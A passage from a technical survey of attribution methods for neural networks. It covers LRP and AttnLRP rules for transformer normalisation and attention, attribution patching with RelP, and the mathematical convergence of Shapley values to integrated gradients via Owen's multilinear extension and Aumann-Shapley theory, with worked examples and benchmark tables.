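Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculate exactly how much attribution is lost through LayerNorm. The attributions to the layer's inputs add up to ε/(ε + Var) times the total for its outputs, where Var is the variance of the inputs. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the total remains.

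Two features are enough to see what happens to the other methods. Let the output be the first component after RMSNorm,

f = x₁ / √(ε + (x₁² + x₂²)/2)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to almost exactly 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| IG, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 4.30 | −3.30 | 1 |
| IG, ε = 10⁻¹² | 7.75 | −6.75 | 1 |
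| Shapley values | 1.21 | −0.21 | 1 |

The IG attributions depend heavily on ε, although changing it has almost no effect on the output at (1, 1). Near the baseline the vector is tiny, so dividing by its size makes the gradients very large. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the output reaches 99.5 per cent of its final value in the first 1 per cent of the line. The gradients for x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs along most of the line, so the two inputs get large attributions that mostly cancel when added together.

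Evenly spaced steps mostly miss this region. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the attributions sum to about 0.012 instead of 1 with 100 steps, and to only 0.95 with 10,000. The completeness check detects this error but not the dependence on ε, because the exact attributions sum to 1 for any ε. A baseline with vectors of ordinary length usually avoids the problem, since the line then doesn't start at zero.

### Holding attention and normalisers constant

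Ali and colleagues found a similar failure in attention. A token affects the output of an attention layer through its own vector and through the attention weights, and gradient times input adds the two effects. If the attention scores and token vectors both average zero, the sum of the attributions differs from the correct total by an amount proportional to the covariance between the scores and the vectors. That covariance is rarely zero, because the network computes the scores from the vectors.

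Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normaliser's denominator as constants during the backward pass. This makes both layers linear, and ordinary gradient times input on the altered network gives the LRP attributions. In PyTorch, this means calling `detach` on the attention weights and the denominator, and the backward pass then takes slightly less compute. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* used the same method to reconstruct a model's output.

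In the RMSNorm example, the remedy gives attributions of (1, 0), which have the correct sum. However, x₂ gets zero even though resetting it to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 1.41, because x₂ affects the output only through the denominator, which the remedy holds constant. Similarly, holding attention weights constant gives a token no credit for changing how much attention another token receives.

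Ali and colleagues tested the attributions on nine datasets of text, digit images and molecules. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the real words from highest attribution to lowest. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as words are restored, which is larger when the words restored first matter most.

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotion in tweets |
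| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| LayerNorm denominator constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the gain comes from LayerNorm. On IMDB, holding only the attention weights constant made the score slightly worse. The new rules also improved the sums of the attributions, which stayed close to the model's output on digit images, while the sums from gradient times input tended to fall as the output rose. The researchers think biases in the linear layers explain the remaining gap between the new rules' sums and the output.

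### Giving attention weights a share

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) pass relevance through the attention weights as well. They give each factor in a product of N factors 1/N of the relevance, a rule they derive from the Shapley value with a zero baseline. For two factors, this is the half-and-half rule with a' = b' = 0. They treat normalisation as Ali and colleagues do. For the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, their rule is the same as gradient times input for that layer. They accept that this rule doesn't preserve the total relevance, because a softmax gives equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so some of its output resembles a bias.

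To measure faithfulness, they removed tokens in order of attribution, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. A larger area between the two curves indicates more faithful attributions. For question answering, they recorded how often the token with the highest attribution was inside the correct answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, IMDB (area) | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
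| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Attention weights constant | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP improved most over treating attention weights as constant on Mixtral, which also has products and softmaxes outside its attention layers. On an image transformer, the two methods scored almost the same, 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for constant attention weights, when both used a rule for linear layers that favours positive contributions. Without that rule, treating attention weights as constant scored 2.53.

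The ranking also depends on the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The table shows how often the verb's subject contained one of the two tokens with the highest attributions.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
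| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |

The two LRP methods ranked in the same order on the larger version of each model, and the researchers could not explain why GPT-2 differs. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb relies on the subject, which is reasonable but not certain.

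Arras and colleagues also proved that both kinds of LRP remain a modified gradient times input. A programmer can rewrite a product ab as half of ab plus another half that the backward pass treats as a constant. This leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient for each factor, so special rules for products don't need the separate implementation that Ancona and colleagues had expected. The rewritten version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

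### When the order of multiplication matters

Splitting a product's attribution equally between two factors at each step makes the result depend on how the software groups the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The attributions are (6, 6, 12) if the product is computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ and (12, 6, 6) if it is computed as x₁(x₂x₃). With a zero baseline, IG and the Shapley value give 8 to each feature under either grouping. AttnLRP's 1/N rule would also give 8 to each if the software treated the three factors as a single product.

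The methods also differ when a factor is repeated. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) lists how they divide the term x₁x₂². From a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ a third of the term and the Shapley value gives it half. Halving the credit at each multiplication gives x₁ half if the software squares x₂ first, but a quarter if it multiplies x₁ by x₂ first.

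The same ambiguity can arise in attention without a softmax, where the software may multiply three matrices in either order. You et al. trained such a model on small digit images and found that the two orders gave the same outputs but different attributions.

On a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, holding the attention weights constant matched occlusion better than AttnLRP did, especially in the middle and later layers. This doesn't contradict AttnLRP's better scores on tests that remove many tokens in turn, because occlusion measures the effect of removing one token alone. A user who wants to predict the effect of removing a single token therefore has some reason to hold attention weights constant, though the evidence comes from one model.

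*Revisiting LRP* points out that these rules ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's place in the text, so some relevance is lost there. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations such as multiplication instead of whole layers, so a new type of layer needs no new rule if it combines operations that already have rules. Baniecki and colleagues measure how each token changes another token's attribution. In a small transformer that adds integers, AttnLRP gave a minus sign and the number after it attributions of opposite sign, and the new scores show how much of each attribution came from the two tokens together.

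### Attribution patching

Researchers also use these methods to find which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour. The direct approach is activation patching, in which they run the model on one prompt while replacing one component's activation with its value from a second prompt. The resulting change in the output is the component's effect. Each component needs its own run, so testing them all is slow on a large model.

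Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activation n, the estimate is

(n on the second prompt − n on the first prompt) × ∂f/∂n on the first prompt

This multiplies the gradient by a difference in an internal activation instead of an input feature, so it has the same difficulties with saturation and normalisation as gradient times input. If the activation is a vector, the result is the dot product of the gradient and the difference. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

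*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in this formula with LRP's modified gradient. It tests the method on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names' roles. The table gives the correlation between the estimated effects and those from activation patching. The MLP layers are the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

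| Model | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

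RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The results are much weaker for Qwen2 7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect correlations on GPT-2 may not hold for large models.

The modified gradient holds LayerNorm's denominator constant and uses a(z)/z as the slope of each nonlinearity, as epsilon-LRP does. For gated MLP layers in Qwen2 and Gemma, it halves the gradient through the product. Halving suits a comparison with zero, but patching compares two prompts. Suppose a gate stays at 3 while the activation it multiplies goes from 2 to 3. The product rises by 3, but the halved gradient predicts a rise of 1.5. The half-and-half rule would use the gate's mean value, 3, and correctly predict a rise of 3. If the error halves every estimate equally, it doesn't change a correlation.

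IG is a slower alternative that averages the gradient over points between the two activations. According to Jafari and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues used it to find sparse feature circuits, small groups of sparse-autoencoder features that together produce a behaviour. Jafari and colleagues repeated that search on Pythia-70M, a small language model, for the task of matching verbs to subjects. The circuits found with 10 steps of IG preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with RelP, but IG required more computation.

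*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP as a modified gradient times input to forecasting models and averages the absolute attributions over many examples. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP to score the components of language models, but holds the attention weights constant, whereas Jafari and colleagues let the gradient pass through them. Two studies that report RelP scores may therefore have used different gradients, and comparing them requires checking the rule each one applies to each type of layer.

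## How the Shapley value becomes integrated gradients as features are divided

On the two-neuron network, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), IG gave (1, 1) and the Shapley value gave (1/2, 3/2). IG averages gradients along a line, while the Shapley value averages the changes in output as features switch from their baseline values to their input values in random orders. Both are integrals along the same diagonal. If we divide each feature's change into many small steps and compute a Shapley value for every step, each feature's total approaches its IG attribution.

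### Owen's multilinear extension

The Shapley value needs the output v(S) only for whole sets of features. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, filled in the space between those sets. Suppose each feature i joins the set independently with probability pᵢ. The expected value of v is then

F(p₁, …, p_d) = Σ over S ⊆ N of [ Π over j in S of pⱼ × Π over j not in S of (1 − pⱼ) ] × v(S)

This function is the multilinear extension of v. At the corners of the unit cube, where every probability is 0 or 1, the set is certain and F equals v. Between the corners, F is linear in each pᵢ when the others stay fixed.

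For the two-neuron network, v is 0 for the empty set and for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone and 2 for both. This gives

F = (1 − p₁)p₂ × 1 + p₁p₂ × 2 = p₂ + p₁p₂

The derivative is p₂ with respect to p₁, and 1 + p₁ with respect to p₂. Setting both probabilities to t and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 and 3/2, the Shapley values. Owen's theorem states that this works for every game:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ(t, …, t) dt

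To prove it, note that F is linear in pᵢ, so its slope is the value of F with feature i certainly in the set minus its value with i certainly out. In other words, the slope is the expected marginal contribution of i to a random set of the other features. If each of the others joins with probability t, a particular set S of k features comes up with probability tᵏ(1 − t)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. Therefore

∂F/∂pᵢ(t, …, t) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of tᵏ(1 − t)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ᵏ × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

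Only the powers of t and 1 − t change along the diagonal, and their integral is

∫₀¹ tᵏ(1 − t)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dt = k! (d − 1 − k)! / d!

which is the weight in the Shapley formula. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove an equivalent form of this integral by integrating by parts, which lowers the power of t by one each time.

A second proof uses no calculus. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) uses it to study large games. Each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so a feature's average marginal contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, so the t in Owen's integral is feature i's arrival time.

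The formula can also be used to estimate Shapley values. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, move t from 0 to 1 in small steps, draw random sets at each value and average the change in output from adding feature i. A refined version also uses the complement of each random set, which serves as a draw for 1 − t. On two datasets, their estimates varied less than those from the same number of random orders. Their pseudocode can add a feature's value twice, so an implementation has to remove feature i from the random set before adding it. *DU-Shapley* (2023), which values datasets instead of features, describes a variant that draws t at random.

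For a model of d features that multiplies together one factor per feature, the sum over sets becomes a single product. The integrand is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1, and *QuadraSHAP* (2026) shows that evaluating it at ⌈d/2⌉ well-chosen values of t is enough to compute the integral exactly. With 20 features, that means evaluating 10 values of t instead of about a million sets.

### Integrated gradients uses the model itself

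IG has the same form as Owen's integral. Let g(t₁, …, t_d) be the model's output when each feature i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way from its baseline value to its input value. By the chain rule, the derivative of g with respect to tᵢ is (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, so

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂tᵢ(t, …, t) dt

The only change from Owen's formula is that g replaces F. The two functions are equal at the corners of the cube, where each feature is at either its baseline value or its input value. Inside the cube, g is the model's output, while F interpolates between the corners. For the two-neuron network, the centre of the cube corresponds to the input (1, 1), where g is 0 and F is 3/4, the average of the four corner outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2.

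With a black baseline, IG at t = 1/2 runs the model on a photograph at half brightness. The Shapley value in effect averages the model's output over many copies of the photograph in which a random half of the pixels are black. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these mixtures less realistic than the dimmed photograph.

A user can compare g and F at the centre by running the model once at the midpoint and several times with a random half of the features at their input values and the rest at baseline. A large gap suggests that the IG and Shapley attributions may differ, but doesn't prove it. For f = x₁² + x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), g is 1/2 at the centre and F is 1, yet IG and the Shapley value both give (1, 1).

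### Cutting each feature into steps

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the methods by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. This gives d × m players, and each order of arrival traces a walk across a grid from the baseline to the input. A feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With m = 1 this is the ordinary Shapley value, whose walks run along the edges of the cube.

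In the earlier example, f = x₁x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), IG gives x₁ a third of the output and the Shapley value gives it half. If each feature moves in m equal steps and x₂ has taken k of its steps, then x₂ = k/m, and the next step of x₁ raises the output by (1/m) × (k/m)².

With m = 2, there are six possible walks. Write 1 for a step of x₁ and 2 for a step of x₂.

| Walk | Contribution of x₁ |
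| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1/8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 5/8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 5/2, so their average is 5/12, which lies halfway between the Shapley value and IG.

Arrival times give the answer for any m. When a step of x₁ arrives at time t, each step of x₂ has already arrived with probability t. The number k therefore has mean mt and variance mt(1 − t), so the average of (k/m)² is t² + t(1 − t)/m. Averaging over t and adding up the m steps of x₁ gives

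share of x₁ = 1/3 + 1/(6m) = (2m + 1)/(6m)

The 1/3 is the average over t from 0 to 1 of t², the value of x₂² on the diagonal, and it equals the IG attribution. The extra 1/(6m) arises because k/m varies around t, which makes the average of (k/m)² larger than t².

The Shapley value for the two-neuron network also approaches IG, but much more slowly. A step of x₁ raises the network's output only when both neurons are on. If x₁ is behind x₂ when the network switches on, the next few steps of x₁ add nothing. For even m, counting the walks gives x₁ an attribution of about 1 − 0.28/√m.

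| Steps per feature | x₁ in x₁x₂² | x₁ in the two-neuron network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.871 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.972 |
| Limit (IG) | 0.333 | 1 |

### Why the walks follow the diagonal

At time t, the fraction of a feature's steps that have arrived averages t, with a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/m). At t = 1/2, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points for an undivided feature, which is either fully in or fully out, 5 points with 100 steps, and 0.5 points with 10,000. With many steps, every feature has moved almost the same fraction of the way from its baseline to its input, so nearly all walks stay close to the diagonal. A step of feature i that arrives at time t adds about (1/m) × ∂g/∂tᵢ(t, …, t), and summing all m steps gives the IG integral.

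Belahcen and Mussard (2026) turn this argument into a proof in *Aumann-SHAP*. They compare the fraction of a feature's steps taken so far with the fraction of all steps taken so far. The probability that these fractions ever differ by more than ε during a walk is at most 2exp(−2mε²). With m = 1,000 steps, the probability that they ever differ by more than 5 percentage points is at most 1.3 per cent for each feature. When the gap is small and the partial derivatives are continuous, their values on the walk are close to their values on the diagonal.

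Players can also be small without being divided. Neyman shows that if the output depends smoothly on a few weighted sums of the players, their Shapley values approach the diagonal integral as the largest weight shrinks. The error becomes small even relative to each player's weight. A model that responds only to the average brightness of a few large regions fits this description, so its pixels' Shapley values should be close to IG.

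Having many features does not by itself make the Shapley value agree with IG. For example, a model might have 10,000 features in 5,000 pairs and add up a term of the form x₁x₂² for each pair. The Shapley value still splits each term equally between its two features, while IG gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

### Games with infinitely many players

Aumann and Shapley (1968) studied this limit in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, which deals with games in which no single player has any special significance. Economists were using such games to model mass phenomena, such as a market with millions of small buyers. Aumann and Shapley published the full theory as a book in 1974.

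In such a game, the players are the points of a continuous interval. Applied to a model, each point is an infinitely small step of some feature. A coalition S contains a fraction μᵢ(S) of feature i's steps, and its payoff is the change in output that those fractions produce:

v(S) = g(μ₁(S), …, μ_d(S)) − g(0, …, 0)

Aumann and Shapley's definition requires a value to be linear in the game and independent of the players' names. The amounts it assigns must add up to the payoff of all players together, and no one may receive a negative amount if adding players never lowers the payoff. For finitely many players, only the Shapley value meets these requirements and also gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff. For infinitely many players, Neyman notes that no value exists on the space of all games, so researchers look for classes of games that have one.

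The 1974 book proves that exactly one value exists on a class called pNA, which contains polynomials in measures such as μᵢ and the limits of those polynomials. If g is continuously differentiable, meaning that its partial derivatives exist and are continuous, the game belongs to this class and its value is

value of S = Σᵢ μᵢ(S) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂tᵢ(t, …, t) dt

For the coalition that contains every step of feature i and nothing else, μᵢ is 1 and the other measures are 0. The Aumann-Shapley formula assigns this coalition IGᵢ, so IG is the Aumann-Shapley value of the model.

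One can also reach this value by treating the infinite game as the limit of finite games and taking the limit of their Shapley values. Delicado and Pachón-García (2024) call this the asymptotic approach in *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value*. According to Neyman, the 1974 book and earlier work by Yakar Kannai established that this limit exists for every game in pNA and equals the game's unique value.

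Neyman also puts Owen's function F and the function g into one framework. Both extend a game to "ideal" coalitions, which may contain a fraction of a player. Integrating the derivatives of the extension along the diagonal gives the Shapley value for F and IG for g.

### What happens without smoothness

A ReLU network is not continuously differentiable, but the Shapley values of the two-neuron network still converged to IG. The network's gradient jumps at only one point of the diagonal, and the walks take a smaller share of their steps near that point as m grows.

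A kink that runs along the whole diagonal is more serious. The 1974 book shows that the minimum of three measures can have no limit of this kind. An example is f = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), where a step raises the output only if its feature has the smallest value. If all three features have the same number of steps, each gets 1/3 by symmetry. If x₁ instead has far fewer steps than the other two, the fraction of its steps already taken varies much more, so x₁ is the smallest about half the time and the shares approach (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Both divisions can be made as fine as we like, so the limit depends on how we divide the features.

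A max-pooling unit creates a similar kink if the values it pools are equal along the whole path from the baseline to the input. IG then depends on how the software assigns gradients to ties. Jean-François Mertens extended the theory to many such functions, including piecewise linear ones, by averaging slopes over small random displacements from the diagonal. For the minimum of three features, this gives each feature 1/3.

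For a threshold function, the limit exists but differs from what gradient software computes. Let f be 1 if x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise, again between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Before the features are divided, x₂ alone crosses the threshold and x₁ alone does not, so the Shapley values are (0, 1). Neyman proved that in a weighted vote among many small voters, the Shapley value of any group approaches its share of the total weight, if the threshold is not too close to zero or to the total. The Shapley values therefore approach (1/3, 2/3) as the features are divided more finely. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so IG software returns (0, 0). The completeness check detects this failure because the attributions sum to 0 but the output changed by 1.

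### Costs and demands

When economists use the Aumann-Shapley value to divide the cost of a shared service, f is the cost, xᵢ is the amount that customer i demands, and the baseline is zero demand. An early use was setting rates for internal telephone calls. Sarpong and Commey accordingly describe IG as a cost-sharing rule with a fixed path.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two ways of charging two customers who demand 5 and 1 units when the cost is (x₁ + x₂)³, which comes to 216. Under the ordinary Shapley value, which economists call the Shapley-Shubik method in cost sharing, the large customer pays 170, or 34 per unit, and the small one pays 46 for a single unit. Under the Aumann-Shapley value, they pay 180 and 36, which is 36 per unit for both.

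Each unit costs more than the one before it, and the Shapley value is calculated with each customer's order as a single block. The small order adds 1 to the total cost if it comes before the large one and 91 if it comes after. If the large customer instead placed five separate orders of one unit, each of the six orders would be charged 36, and the large customer's total charge would rise from 170 to 180. Under the Aumann-Shapley value, the large customer pays 180 either way.

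Equal prices for equal units seem fair when the cost depends only on total demand. When customers demand different things, the comparison is less clear. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with demands of 5 and 1, IG charges the whole cost of 1 to x₂, because x₂ is always the smaller quantity along the line. The Shapley value charges 1/2 to each, because neither demand produces any cost without the other. (The paper prints Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, but these don't follow from its definition.)

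Cost-sharing theory assumes that demands are non-negative and that more demand never lowers the cost. Models often break both conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi prove that every attribution problem with bounded derivatives is the difference between two cost-sharing problems. They shift the baseline to zero, reverse the sign of any feature that is then negative, and add a linear function steep enough that the output never falls as a feature increases. Subtracting the linear function's attributions from the result gives the attributions for the original model.

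For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can fall as x₂ rises, but adding x₂ turns it into max(x₁, x₂), which never falls. At (3, 1), the Aumann-Shapley charges for the maximum are (3, 0), and subtracting (0, 1) for the added x₂ gives the IG attributions for the original function, (3, −1). The same subtraction turns the Shapley charges for the maximum, (2.5, 0.5), into the original function's Shapley values, (2.5, −0.5). This reduction lets results about cost sharing, including a separate theorem that singles out the straight path, apply to models.

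### Aumann-SHAP and finite steps

The classical theory is about the limit, while Belahcen and Mussard make the finite version practical to compute. They begin with a pair of inputs, such as a rejected loan application and a changed version that the model accepts. They split the difference in output into one part for each feature alone and one for each group of features. A group's part, which they call an interaction pot, appears only when all the features in the group change. The ordinary Shapley value divides each pot equally among the group's features, while Aumann-SHAP divides it by treating steps in the features' changes as players.

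The calculation is manageable because the output depends only on how many steps each feature has taken, not on which ones. With three features and ten steps each, the method needs 1,331 grid points, while the 30 steps, treated as separate players, form about a billion sets. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of features in a pot.

The paper proves that if a pot's surface is continuously differentiable, the shares converge to the diagonal integral as the number of steps for every feature grows. Adding a feature's shares across all its pots then gives its IG attribution. Aumann-SHAP can also run on tree-based models, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU networks in general, although the paper lists multilayer networks among the smooth models.

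On German credit data, the method ranked the features differently from the ordinary Shapley value for 17 of 138 applicants. For one applicant, whose score rose by 0.657, using five steps per feature increased the share of the rise due to the checking account from 0.333 to 0.439 and reduced the share due to credit history from 0.177 to 0.093. In a heart-disease example, cholesterol's share of one interaction changed from 0.0034 to −0.0044.

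Belahcen and Mussard describe such changes as corrections of errors in the Shapley value. Their evidence is the model x₁x₂² + x₃, where they take the diagonal integral itself as the ground truth. Convergence to that integral confirms the theorem, but it can't show that IG divides an interaction better than the Shapley value does. The heart-disease example also has no independent measure of cholesterol's true share.

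Some features also have no intermediate values, such as whether an applicant has a checking account. For categorical features, the paper proposes averaging the model's outputs at the two endpoints, which is Owen's construction for that feature. If this averaging applies to every feature in a pot and each has the same number of steps, the split stays equal however fine the steps are.

The paper suggests increasing the number of steps until no share has changed by more than 0.1 percentage points over three successive refinements, and reports that 5 to 15 steps were enough in its tests. For x₁x₂², this rule stops at 16 steps, when x₁'s share is still about 1 percentage point above its limit. The rule only measures how much the shares are changing, and shares that change slowly can still differ from IG. The paper also prints a share of 0.333 at 50 steps, but the exact value is 101/300, or 0.337.

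### OperatorSHAP and finer grids

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of games with infinitely many players to neural operators. These networks take a whole function as input, such as the air velocity around a cylinder, sampled at any number of points. Each point in space is a player, so a finer grid has more players and each receives a smaller attribution.

One construction divides space among a fixed set of smooth, overlapping masks. If a coalition of points covers half of a mask, the input under that mask moves halfway from the baseline to its actual value. Each mask therefore acts as a feature, and the points of space act as the steps by which it moves. If the network is continuously differentiable, the resulting game belongs to pNA, so it has a unique Aumann-Shapley value, and the Shapley values on finer grids converge to it. For each mask, this value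 equals IG applied to the part of the input function under that mask.

The paper also proves that a common design, the Fourier neural operator, meets this condition if its nonlinearity is smooth and maps zero to zero. This adds a step missing from the classical results, which assume a suitable game without showing that a particular kind of neural network produces one.

However, the convergence theorem applies to one fixed set of masks. In practice, Stiller and colleagues define new masks for every grid, so each sample point is at either its baseline or its input value. They acknowledge this difference and rely on experiments to support the method. The table shows the median correlation between IG with 50 steps and detailed estimates of the Shapley values on two sets of fluid simulations.

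| Simulation | 64 points | 256 points | 1,024 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgers equation, one dimension | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| Shallow water, two dimensions | 0.729 | 0.915 | 0.898 |

The correlations don't rise steadily with resolution, perhaps partly because the Shapley estimates become noisier with more points. The high correlations for the Burgers equation are weak evidence of convergence. The researchers found that most of their games were close to additive, and IG and the Shapley value agree on additive games at any resolution.

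They used the theory to train a separate network, the explainer, to predict attributions on grids of any size in one pass. Training it saves computation only after about 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaces. They also tested an output that is 1 if the prediction is closer to its value for the actual input than to its value for the baseline, and 0 otherwise. IG's attributions were zero everywhere, as they are for any threshold. The explainer's attributions had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with the Shapley estimates on the shallow-water data.

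## When integrated gradients equals the discrete Shapley value

Dividing features into ever smaller steps turns the Shapley value into IG, but on some models the two agree without any dividing. A box with the baseline x' and the input x at opposite corners helps show which models these are. Each corner takes each feature's value from either x' or x. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) explain that the Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs at the corners, while IG integrates the gradient along the main diagonal from x' to x.

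Each method therefore ignores information that the other uses. The function x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ is 0 at all four corners of the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its Shapley values are (0, 0). Its partial derivatives are nonzero at most points on the diagonal, and IG gives (−1/6, 1/6). For x₁(x₁ − x₂)², both partial derivatives are 0 everywhere on the diagonal, so IG gives (0, 0). But the output is 1 at the corner (1, 0), and the Shapley values are (1/2, −1/2).

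### Additive and multilinear functions

In an additive model, f = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), IG gives each feature the change in its own function from baseline to input, even if that function is nonlinear. The Shapley value is the same, because switching the feature from its baseline to its input value changes the output by that amount regardless of the order in which features are switched.

A multilinear function can also contain products of different features, such as x₁x₂ or x₁x₂x₃, but no squares. Its corner values determine it everywhere inside the box, so the diagonal adds no new information. The model is then its own multilinear extension, and Owen's theorem gives the equality. For x₁x₂, both methods follow the half-and-half rule. For x₁x₂x₃, both give x₁

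(x₁ − x'₁) × (2x'₂x'₃ + 2x₂x₃ + x'₂x₃ + x₂x'₃) / 6

Both methods are linear, so they also agree on any sum of a multilinear function and an additive function. These sums include regression models whose interaction terms are products of different features, as Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* gives the example of a company that buys a good abroad, where spending is quantity × price × exchange rate. The quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The first row below comes from the paper, and the second comes from the formula above.

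| Method | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at the final values × change | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| IG and the Shapley value | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

For a product of d features, the paper also gives an algorithm that computes each attribution in a number of steps proportional to d², instead of evaluating all 2^d corners.

Even when the two methods agree, their attributions depend on how the user defines the features. In another of the paper's examples, an advertiser pays for clicks on two kinds of advertisement. Search advertisements rise from $1 to $2 per click, with 100 clicks in both periods. Website advertisements rise from 1 cent to 2 cents per click, and their clicks rise from 100 to 10,000. Total spending rises from $101 to $400. If the model treats the two kinds separately, both methods attribute a rise of $150.50 to the higher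 prices. If it multiplies total clicks by the average price, both attribute a fall of about $2,397 to price, because the average drops from 50.5 cents to 4 cents. The paper recommends the separate calculation, since both prices doubled.

### Routes along the edges

Each order of switching features from their values in x' to their values in x traces a route along the edges of the box between the two points. With d features there are d! routes, and the Shapley value averages over all of them. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, compare these routes with the single straight route that IG takes. Only one feature changes along an edge, so integrating its partial derivative gives the change in output between the edge's endpoints, and the Shapley value can be computed from those outputs without gradients.

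With two features, one edge route passes above the diagonal and the other below it. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ says how much the slope for one feature changes as the other moves. Draw x₁ horizontally and x₂ vertically, and suppose both features increase. Let A be the integral of the mixed derivative over the triangle above the diagonal, and B its integral over the triangle below. By Stokes' theorem, x₂ contributes IG₂ − A if it moves first and IG₂ + B if it moves second. Averaging the two gives

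Shapley₂ − IG₂ = (B − A) / 2

By completeness, the gap for x₁ has the same size and the opposite sign. For x₁x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the mixed derivative is 2x₂, which gives A = 2/3 and B = 1/3. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore 1/6 below its IG attribution of 2/3.

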